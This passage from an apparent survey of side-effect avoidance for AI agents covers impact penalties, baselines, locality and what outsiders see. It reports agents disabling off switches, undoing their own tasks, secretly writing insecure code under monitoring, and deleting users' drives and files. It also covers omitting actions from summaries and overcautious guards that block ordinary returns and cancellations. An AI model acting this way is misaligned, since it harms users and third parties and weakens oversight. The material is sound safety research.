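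Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where *R* is the main reward, λ sets the level of caution, and Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The reasoning is that designers often get the main goal slightly wrong, and correcting it later doesn't help if the agent has already broken something the corrected goal requires. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if it isn't one of the auxiliary goals. In the experiments, the auxiliary goals were random rewards for being in different states, and five were enough to prevent side effects.

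Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalizes the agent as much for gaining an ability as for losing one. This is meant to discourage the agent from interfering with its off switch. An agent about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

### What to compare the action with

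The choice of baseline affects what the agent does, sometimes perversely. There are three common choices:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so agents using this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This fixes the sushi problem but can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes the result of its own task. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the agent collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.
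- Stepwise inaction is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent pays for each change once, when it makes it, and has nothing to gain from putting the vase back.

Stepwise inaction alone misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The agent therefore has to simulate the next several steps with and without the action, which requires a model of the world.

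Turner and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty on five small grids. An agent passed if it avoided the side effect and, where possible, completed the task.

| Method | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet already on its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
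| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last row shows the full method. A version that learned without a model of the world passed every test except the off-switch test, because it didn't look far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and an absolute difference, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure states or goals.

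The results also depend on implementation details. Krakovna and colleagues used the same off-switch test and found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, but in the table, the attainable utility agent with that baseline fails. Each grid tests for one known failure, so an agent that passes all five may still fail in other ways.

### Why a late correction justifies caution

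Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar penalty from the more basic problem of how an agent should act before it knows its true goal. The agent knows only how likely each possible goal is, and it learns nothing more about the true goal until a person reveals it at some later step.

The best policy balances the reward the agent can expect now against its ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. For example, an Uber driver without a passenger does well to wait close to many likely pick-ups.

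Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of learning the true goal at every step. Let *R̄*(*s*) be the reward in state *s*, averaged over the possible goals, and *V̄*(*s*) the average value the agent could achieve from *s* once it knew the goal. The best policy before the correction then maximises, at each step,

(1 − *p*) *R̄*(*s*) + *p* *V̄*(*s*)

with future steps discounted by (1 − *p*)δ. Dividing by 1 − *p* doesn't change which policy is best. Nor does subtracting the value the agent would have had by doing nothing, since its choices don't affect that value. With *s*∅ for the state after doing nothing, this gives

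*R̄*(*s*) − *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*V̄*(*s*∅) − *V̄*(*s*))

This objective is expected reward minus a penalty for lost ability, weighted by how soon the agent is likely to be corrected. At *p* = 0.5 the weight is 1, and at *p* = 0.1 it is about 0.11. If nobody will ever correct the agent, the weight is 0 and the agent should maximize expected reward alone. This is somewhat worrying for unattended agents, because their mistakes may go uncorrected for longest.

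The derived penalty differs slightly from attainable utility preservation because gains in ability reduce it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent rewarded for its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it. Their model rules this out by assuming that the person always reveals the true goal and that the agent can't affect when. Real users are less dependable and may learn what they wanted only after seeing what the agent has done.

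### Objections to impact penalties

Doing nothing isn't always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that, if doing nothing is the baseline, an agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. The objection matters less for most office software, which can usually stop without harm, although stopping halfway through moving a database may cause damage.

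Offsetting is also sometimes what people want. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, an example from later work by Krakovna and others. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. With the inaction baseline, it has a reason to close the door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

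Neither baseline distinguishes opening the door, which was a means to the task, from saving the vase, which was its purpose. One proposed fix keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh harm done after the task is finished. They add that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent rewarded for as long as its task stays complete has a reason to avoid being switched off.

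Their objection about sensitivity probably applies most to capable agents. In a complex world, any action changes countless details, so a penalty on all change makes the agent do nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the agent acts, the penalty may be too small to prevent serious harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent also foresees more of the trivial changes. Lindner and colleagues compare an agent whose movements slightly alter the weather with one that causes a hurricane. Somebody still has to specify which changes matter, although impact penalties were supposed to make that unnecessary.

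### The penalty for the notes and the accusation

Examples B and C show how much depends on the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are two, "read the notes" and "write code", each worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. Ignoring discounting, the penalties are:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after deleting the notes (B) | Value after posting and deleting the accusation (C) |
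|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Write code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

For B, the penalty is |0 − 1| + |1 − 1| = 1, or 0.5 if divided by the scale of 2. For C, the agent can read the notes and write code just as well after the post as before it, so posting and deleting both score 0. The agent would still score 0 if it left the accusation up permanently.

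Different auxiliary goals change the scores:

- With "write code" as the only goal, deleting the notes also scores 0.
- If the disk was full, adding "store a large dataset" raises the score for B from 1 to 2, because the deletion makes room and gains count as changes.
- Adding "query the customer database" gives E, the deletion of a company's live database, a score of 1. Without that goal E scores 0, and with it E scores the same as B, because the formula counts the agent's goals and not the customers affected.
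- Adding "file a bug report" gives C a score of 1 if the issue tracker suspends the agent's account, but that measures a loss to the agent and not to the person it accused.
- Adding "keep the accusation from being believed" gives C a positive score, provided that the agent can predict what readers will believe.

That last goal also recreates the problem with the open door. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone reads and believes the accusation during each step it stays up. Posting it lowers the value of the goal from 1 to 0.7, for a penalty of 0.3. If nobody has read it by the next step, deleting it keeps the value at 1, while doing nothing would let it fall to 0.7. The agent therefore receives a second penalty of 0.3 for deleting the post and none for leaving it up. Penalising only losses would remove the penalty for deleting the post, but it would also remove the protection for the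 off switch.

The measure handles backups better. If the agent knows about a backup and can restore the notes from it in ten extra steps, and δ is 0.99, the value of "read the notes" falls only to about 0.90, so the penalty for B is about 0.1.

Random auxiliary goals worked in the grids because the state described everything there, so the goals covered everything. A language-model agent has no complete description of its surroundings. Researchers have also proposed penalties based on other agents' welfare or on the number of features an action changes. These penalties could count losses that the agent doesn't share.

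### Successors for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The main agent proposes several actions and rates the usefulness *U* of each. One of the options, *a*₀, is a cautious default. If *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*, the system picks the action with the highest

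*U*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The system also adjusts λ after each action. The user chooses a target rate of bad outcomes, α. The system observes a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a harmless one, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where η is a step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One bad outcome therefore raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, which is how the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at no more than one in twenty. The proof of this limit assumes that the system observes every loss, that the default is always safe, and that the overseers never score another action exactly like the default.

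Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming tasks. In about half of them, the main agent had secret instructions to write insecure code in its most thorough solution. Ten smaller models reviewed each solution along with four random files from the project, and the agent's least thorough solution served as the default.

| Selection method | Insecure solutions chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
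| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of insecure code are close to the targets, but they would be even if the overseers couldn't recognise insecure code, because λ would rise until the system chose the default often enough to meet the target. A better test of the overseers is how many tasks the system solves at a given rate of insecure code. Choosing at random between the default and the most thorough solution, in proportions that give 5.0% insecure code, would solve about 13.5% of tasks. The system solved 14.3%, or two or three more tasks out of 300. At the 25% target, the advantage is about four tasks, so the overseers seem to have contributed something, but not much.

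Adjusting λ did help when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati compared their method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ in a grid game where the number of animals the agent might harm rose and fell with the seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, the agent earned a reward of 70 with their method and 62 with the fixed λ.

An overseer can score anything, including harm to a person named in a public post, so this penalty can be above 0 for C, where the original was 0, if the overseers notice the harm. The absolute value again counts improvements as deviations, so an action that every overseer prefers to the default still gets a penalty. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for very rare disasters. For example, an agent could meet a target of one bad outcome in twenty and still delete a customer database.

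The POLAR guard also uses the planning approach. Before each tool call, it searches its hand-written rules for a way to undo the call. Some inverses work only under certain conditions, so Kang and colleagues also give the guard a record of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn. The guard doesn't simulate the state after the call, which is one reason the undo may fail.

Tools with effects outside the system score 0, as irreversible ones do. If the rules list posting to a public tracker as an external effect, the guard blocks C, which attainable utility preservation scored as harmless. It also blocks B when there is no backup. But B, C and E would then all score 0, so the scores wouldn't show how much worse one is than another. The simple reachability penalty had the same problem with vases.

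It isn't clear that the search itself helps. In one experiment on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed rules until the guard refused almost every call that would change anything. This guard raised the average task score by 0.087 over an unguarded agent, while the full set of rules raised it by 0.080. Each version had its own baseline run and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two are effectively tied. The guard probably did poorly on retail tasks because the calls it blocked most often there were returns, exchanges and cancellations.

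All of these methods can detect that deleting the notes removes something if the agent's training, auxiliary goals or tool rules cover the notes. None of them detects harm to the person accused in C or the customers in E unless someone has written a goal or rule that covers it, or an overseer notices. Even a method that detects the customers' loss may score it no higher than one user's missing notes.

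## Locality: how far an action's effects reach

Deleting one user's notes (example B) and deleting a company's customer database (example E) can score the same on reversibility, although far more people lose something in E. Locality is supposed to capture that difference, but people use "local" in at least three senses, and an action can be local in one sense but not in the others.

### Three meanings of "local"

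An action might count as local because:

- the agent writes only inside a technical boundary, such as a sandbox, a project folder or the user's own computer
- the action affects only what belongs to the principal
- the action changes few things in the world.

Any two of these can come apart, in either direction. In the table, the technical boundary is the user's computer.

| Action | Writes only inside the boundary | Affects only what the principal owns | Changes few things |
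|---|---|---|---|
| Save a file in a folder that syncs to colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rename a file in the user's private cloud storage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reformat every file in the user's own project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change one setting on a shared test server (D) | No | No | Yes |

The synced folder is probably the easiest case to misjudge. A sandbox can confine the agent to that folder, but the syncing program runs outside the sandbox and copies the agent's changes to every colleague's computer.

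Describing the world as a list of variables, such as the contents of each file and the value of each setting, makes the three senses easier to compare. The reach of an action is then the set of variables that differ because of it:

Reachₜ(*s*, *a*) = {variables whose value *t* steps later depends on whether the agent took *a* in *s* or did nothing}

Each variable also has owners, meaning everyone whose property it is or whose work depends on it. An action is local in the technical sense if Reach₀, the set of variables it changes immediately, lies inside the boundary. It is local in the ownership sense if the principal is the only owner of every variable in its reach, now and later. It is local in the third sense if its reach contains few variables. For the synced file, Reach₀ contains only the user's copy, but a minute later the reach contains everyone's copies.

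The number of variables an action changes depends on how someone lists them. A customer database could count as one variable or as 100,000, one for each customer's record. If it counts as one, deleting it changes no more variables than deleting the notes. Identifying the owners depends less on this choice, because the customers depend on the database however it is divided.

### Low impact on the whole world

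Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define a small effect on the world in general. They were thinking of a very powerful AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, that might take over the Earth's resources to achieve it. Listing everything such an AI must not do seems hopeless, so they proposed penalising it for changing the world much at all:

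*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and *μ* is the penalty's weight. *u* has an upper limit but *R* does not, so that success at the task can't outweigh an unlimited amount of impact.

Every action moves countless atoms, so *R* has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein do this with coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody needs to care about these variables individually. The idea is to use millions or billions of them, so that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if all their coarse variables match, and one version of the penalty is

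*R* = max over cells *w* of |P(*w* | *X*) − P(*w* | not *X*)|

where *X* is the event that the AI was switched on. This is an inaction baseline. To give the world without the AI a probability above zero, the switch-on signal passes through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

Comparing probabilities excludes chaotic effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who then decides a very close election. The breakfast may have changed the winner, but nobody could have predicted which way, so it hardly changes each candidate's probability of winning.

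The formula can understate the AI's effect when there are many cells. If the world is equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 cells without the AI, and equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 others with it, no cell's probability changes by more than 0.001, so *R* is only 0.001. Adding up the changes across cells would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that other measures of distance could work.

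Armstrong and Levinstein also recognise that lowering *μ* until the AI acts may make it dangerous, a difficulty Lindner and colleagues later raised about λ. There may be no safe setting, because news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or later AI research. One remedy is to leave the AI's answer out of the comparison and penalise only its other effects, but then the penalty does not make the answer itself safe.

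The measure is much too coarse for an office agent. Deleting someone's notes doesn't affect the air pressure in Dhaka, and deleting a customer database might not noticeably affect the Shanghai stock exchange. A useful version would need variables much closer to the agent's work, and somebody would have to decide which of them the agent may change.

### Asking which changes are allowed

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the user decide what the agent may change, but try to ask as little as possible. They divide the variables, which they call features, into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the unsure ones alone until the user says otherwise.

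In their example, a robot has to reach a switch on the far side of an office. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The next fastest routes involve moving one of two boxes, which might hold something fragile, and opening a door. A slower route goes around the boxes but still needs the door. The office also has a third box and another door that would never help. The robot should ask only about the carpet, the two useful boxes and the useful door, and it works this out as follows:

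1. Assume that every uncertain feature may change, and find the best plan.
2. Note which uncertain features that plan changes.
3. Forbid different combinations of the noted features, find the best plan for each, and note any further features these plans change.
4. Stop when no new features turn up.

This leaves four features and 16 combinations to consider, of which a shortcut skips 11.

If the robot may ask only once, about at most *k* features, it has to choose among possible questions. Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of its best safe plan after it asks about the features in *q*, when the user would in fact allow changes to the features in *c*. The maximum regret of *q* is

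MR(*q*) = max over *q*′ and *c* of [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)]

or how much better another question could have turned out, in the worst case. The robot asks the question for which this number is smallest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as an exhaustive search did, in less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when many features mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, choosing features at random worked about as well. In a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers look for the fewest questions that either lead to a safe plan or prove that none exists.

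Asking a reviewer which variables an agent may change could save a lot of the reviewer's attention. Permission to change the settings on a test server covers dozens of later commands that might otherwise each prompt the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues also allow conditional permissions, such as permission to open a door as long as it is closed again by the end.

The method requires the agent to know exactly which features each action changes. It also takes the user's permission as final, although users can permit changes to things that aren't theirs. If a user says the agent may change the test server, the agent will do so even if a colleague is in the middle of a test.

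### Measuring what others lose

Impact penalties in reinforcement learning mostly measure the agent's own abilities. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) instead count the goals that an action prevents others in the same environment from achieving. They compare this with counting the facts that a plan changes even though its goal doesn't require it.

In one of their test problems, a robot truck drives to a factory through a grid where a beaver and a raccoon live. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells on its way.

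| What the planner minimises | Unrequested changes | Animal goals blocked, out of 3 | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Unrequested changes | 13 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

Making fewer changes didn't help the animals, because the remaining oil was still in their way. In a benchmark problem about painting floor tiles, reducing unrequested changes from six to two increased blocked goals from none to one. But in a storage problem, reducing the changes from 14 to 10 removed both of the blocked goals. Klassen and colleagues are reluctant to generalise, since so much depends on the problem. Still, these results show that the number of changes is an unreliable guide to the harm others suffer.

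They also count cases where someone can still reach a goal, but not in the way they had planned. For example, an agent might move a shared file to a new folder. Colleagues can still find it, but every script that used the old location stops working.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, bring the idea to reinforcement learning. The agent gets its ordinary reward *r* at each step, multiplied by a coefficient α₁. At its last step, it also gets a reward for the state in which it leaves things for others:

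final reward = α₁*r* + δα₂*F*

*F* depends on how well others can do from that state, δ is the discount factor, and α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to others. *F* can be the average value others can expect, the value for whoever would be worst off, or an average that gives no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start.

The first experiments use the plain average and take place in a shared kitchen, where one agent cooks and then another does. Each cell below gives the extra steps for the first cook, then for the next one.

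| Task | Ignores others | Considers only what it could do later itself | Considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut dish | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad example, an agent that ignores others leaves the fridge open and the food spoils. The method in the middle column, adapted from later work by Krakovna and others, prevents this because the agent itself would need the food. It fails in the peanut example because the next cook has an allergy that the first doesn't, so someone has to disinfect the kitchen rather than just wipe it down. In the salt example, a tall agent may put the shaker on a shelf that a shorter cook can't easily reach. In the cookie example, both considerate agents turn on the oven before they leave, which saves the next cook two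 steps.

This approach can distinguish deleting the notes (B) from deleting the customer database (E). Suppose each person has a separate coefficient of 1, and 10,000 customers each lose as much in E as the one user loses in B. The loss in E then counts 10,000 times as much. But if *F* is the value for whoever is worst off, the two deletions score the same, because in both cases somebody loses everything they had at stake.

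The coefficients also determine whose interests the agent favors. In one grid, the shortest route crosses a garden whose owner hates trespassers. An agent that cares slightly about the owner walks around the garden, while one that cares a lot builds a fence, which considerably reduces its own reward and forces a third agent to take the longer route too. In another grid, a little concern for the next worker makes the agent return a shared key, which barely reduces its own reward. With much more concern, it hauls extra materials for the next worker, and the average reward of the two falls.

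In all of these experiments, the agent received a description of what others wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong description could make the agent do harm, and that rewards for different people may not be on comparable scales. An agent editing a company's files would have to work out for itself who relies on each one, and it may have very little information to work from.

### Local damage can be severe

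The deleted notes in example B are local in all three senses. They were on the user's own disk, they belonged to the user, and they may have been a single file. But they may also have held years of work, so an action that affects only one person can still harm that person badly.

In 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a photographer's entire D: drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The photographer was using it to write a program for rating and sorting photos. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files, but aimed the command at the top level of the drive. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the photographer couldn't recover the files. They had turned on a mode that lets the agent run commands without asking.

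The account comes mainly from the user, who posted a video showing the agent's console. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating. Most of the lost files had copies on another drive, so the case is better evidence of how easily an agent can destroy a user's own data than of how much a user can lose. *CRITICAL BUG*, an uncorroborated post on Google's developer forum, describes a worse loss, in which Antigravity wiped a C: drive holding decades of personal files that the user could not recover.

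Ownership affects who can accept the risk. The photographer chose to run the agent without prompts, a choice the customers in E never had. The photographer took part of the blame but argued that Google shared it for shipping a tool with no guard against such commands.

### Local edits can spread later

An edit to a source file (example A) is local when the agent makes it. But many software teams use automated deployment, in which a program installs each new version of the shared code on the live servers. Reach₀ contains only the edited file, but an hour later the reach may include the company's website and every order placed on it. Restoring the file afterwards doesn't recover lost orders. Impact penalties that measured effects only one step ahead had the same problem with the vase on the conveyor belt.

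One solution is to let the edit through and check the step that spreads it. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic allows edits inside the project folder without review because version control lets people inspect them later. By default, the automated reviewer blocks the agent from starting a deployment or pushing changes straight to the main branch, the shared version that teams often deploy from.

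This works as long as the agent has to take another action before the edit can spread. If the folder syncs by itself, or a scheduled job runs the edited script every night, the agent takes no further action for the reviewer to block. The check then has to come before the edit, or someone has to build it into the program that spreads the edit.

### Why agents misjudge reach

An agent usually sees a resource as a name, a path or an ID number, and none of these reliably shows who depends on it. Anthropic lists this as one of four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". It searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have been a colleague's. In another,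 a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it started deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

Sometimes the path itself is misleading. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one. A command that follows a junction can delete files far outside the folder it names. In another case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

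Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give more general reasons why agents don't foresee their side effects. Designers can't anticipate every effect, so the agent's model of the world leaves some out. The agent may also be used in a different setting from the one it was trained in, and different users object to different things. The difference in setting seems especially relevant to shared resources, because an agent that has practised mostly on disposable copies, where nothing belongs to anyone else, may well treat a live server as disposable too.

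Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. Before deleting something, the software around the agent can follow any links to the real location, look up the recorded owner, and check whether the agent created the item during the current session. Anthropic's default rules use the last check, and block the agent from modifying shared resources or jobs it didn't create. This check is less reliable in a long session, because a colleague may have started using something the agent made an hour ago.

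## Third-party visibility: what changes when outsiders see an action

The false accusation on a public issue tracker (example C) causes harm when people read it. Third-party visibility is whether outsiders can observe an action or its result. It matters because people act on what they have seen, and may keep doing so after the agent has removed it.

### Who can see the action

The list of variables that described an action's reach works here too. Each outsider observes some of the variables and not others, so the outsiders who have noticed something after *t* steps are

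Seenₜ(*s*, *a*) = {third parties whose observations up to step *t* depend on whether the agent took *a* in *s* or did nothing}

The people who see an action may not be the people it affects. When an agent changes a setting on a shared test server (example D), it immediately affects a colleague's tests, but the colleague doesn't notice until a test behaves oddly. In contrast, most people who read the accusation have no stake in the page or in the person it names.

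Before an agent acts, a guard can estimate only who could see the action. Even afterwards, it is often impossible to find out who saw it. A website may count visits to a page, but not the people who heard about it from a visitor.

Visibility to outsiders is separate from visibility to the principal, and all four combinations occur:

| | Outsiders can see it | Outsiders can't see it |
|---|---|---|
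| The principal sees it | The agent files a public bug report and links to it in its summary | The agent edits a local file and shows the user the changes |
| The principal doesn't see it | The agent emails a customer and leaves this out of its summary | The agent deletes a local file and leaves this out of its summary |

Logs usually help only the principal. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that an operator can hold a complete record of what an agent did while the person it affected is not notified and cannot ask for a correction. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and the counts cover what developers publish, which may be less than what they have built.

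Who counts as an outsider depends on who the principal is. A message on a company's internal forum is visible to third parties if the principal is one employee, but not if the principal is the whole company.

### How outsiders find out

Outsiders can learn of an action in several ways:

- Intended disclosure is an action whose purpose is to tell someone something, such as sending an email or publishing a report.
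- Incidental notification happens when the action has some other purpose but the software tells people about it anyway. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar may email everyone invited.
- Mere observability means that outsiders could see the change if they looked, but nothing alerts them. A new file in a little-used public code repository is an example.

An email usually arrives within seconds, and the recipient then has a copy that the sender can't delete. Automatic notifications work the same way. If an issue tracker emails every new post to its subscribers, deleting an accusation from the tracker doesn't delete the emailed copies.

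When outsiders can see an action but have not yet done so, there is a real chance of correcting it before anyone notices. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any hour that someone looks at a new file. The chance that someone has seen it rises to about 38% after a day. Search engines and archiving services may considerably shorten the time available to correct it.

Incidental notifications are probably the hardest disclosures for a guard to predict. A tool called "send email" plainly discloses something, but "update event" may or may not, depending on the calendar software's settings and perhaps on who has subscribed to the calendar.

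### Side effects on what people believe

Most research on side effects concerns physical changes, such as broken vases. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend the idea to changes in what people know or believe. An epistemic side effect is a change of this kind that the agent's objective did not ask for. They describe several types:

- False beliefs. The agent may say something untrue, or do something that onlookers misinterpret. It may also change the world without telling people, so that beliefs which used to be accurate no longer are. If you secretly eat the chocolate cake in the fridge, your housemate still expects to have some after dinner.
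- Ignorance. A robot that tidies a room may leave its owner not knowing where anything is.
- Harmful true beliefs. Bob thinks the mall is closed but that it would be safe if it were open. In fact it is open, and there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant truthfully tells him that it is open, he may go and get infected. Revealing private information, such as plans for a surprise party, also belongs here.

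Hidden actions cause some of these epistemic side effects. The housemate is wrong about the cake because nobody saw it being eaten, and the colleague in example D is wrong about the test server for the same reason. Hiding an agent's actions therefore changes which side effects occur but doesn't prevent them.

In a talk of the same name, McIlraith (2023) argued that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see a broken vase and respond to it but can't inspect each other's beliefs. Likewise, software can confirm that the post containing the accusation is gone, but not that its readers have changed their minds.

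### A reward that accounts for what people have seen

Klassen and colleagues adapted the method from *Be Considerate*, which rewards an agent at its last step for the situation it leaves to others. In their version, a robot acts first and can see everything, and then a human acts who can see only part of the world. The robot's ordinary reward *r* counts with weight α₁ at every step. At the last step, the total is

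final reward = α₁*r* + δα₂ E[*V*(*h*, *s*)]

Here *s* is the state the robot leaves things in, and *h* is everything the human observed while the robot was working. *V*(*h*, *s*) is the total reward the human can expect from then on, α₂ is its weight, and δ is the discount factor. The robot doesn't know exactly what the human wants, so E averages over the possibilities.

The new element is *h*. The state determines what the human will find in each cupboard, but the human chooses which cupboard to open based on what they have seen. If the formula left out *h*, the robot would plan for a human who already knew where everything was.

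### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the reward in a simulated kitchen. The robot prepares a meal and leaves, then the human comes in to do their own task. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point. The human can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't observe what the robot does. The five experiments are lettered A to E but are unrelated to the five examples with the same letters.

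In experiments A, B and C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both the utensils and the dishes, and can put them back in either cupboard. In D, a sign warns that the floor is wet, but the robot knocks the sign over if it takes the shortest route. In E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food, doesn't realise it has expired, and eats it.

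The table gives the extra cost to the human after each of three robots has used the kitchen.

| Experiment | Robot considers what the human has seen | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B: human wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: human wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | Task impossible | 0 |
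| D: wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E: expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot that ignores the human puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the human sees everything chooses the right-hand cupboard, which would be more convenient for someone who could see through the doors. In A and C, the human happens to look in that cupboard first.

The robot is no longer lucky in experiments D and E. A human who could see the water wouldn't need the sign, so the robot walks over it. Someone who knew the food had expired wouldn't eat it, so the robot leaves the cupboard open. This robot gives the human's interests as much weight as the successful robot does, but in these two experiments it does as much harm as the robot that ignores the human.

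The robot gave up little to avoid the harm. Putting the utensils and dishes back where they came from lowered its reward by 4 points, walking round the sign lowered it by 2, and closing the cupboard took one step. But the human's reward counted about four times as much as the robot's. With equal weights, the robot probably wouldn't have put everything back, because doing so saves the human only 3.5 points on average compared with using the corner cupboard.

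This 2023 work used a very small simulated world. The robot learned its own behaviour, but Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's by hand, including where the human would look and in what order. An office agent would have to work out for itself what each colleague has seen and what they would conclude from it. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a language model might predict this.

The formula also puts no direct penalty on false beliefs. If someone comes to believe something false but loses nothing by it, the robot's reward is unaffected. Many readers of the false accusation would be in that position, while the harm would fall on the person it names. The formula would include that harm only if the agent also considered the accused person's future and predicted how readers would treat them.

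A follow-up paper, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith's *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, represents beliefs explicitly, so a designer can state, for example, that Bob should know where an object is and Alice should not. Keeping everyone accurately informed can make a plan much longer. In one of the larger test problems, a plan that only reached the goal had 7 steps, while one that also tried to give eight other agents as many true beliefs as possible had 32.

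### Phantom compensation

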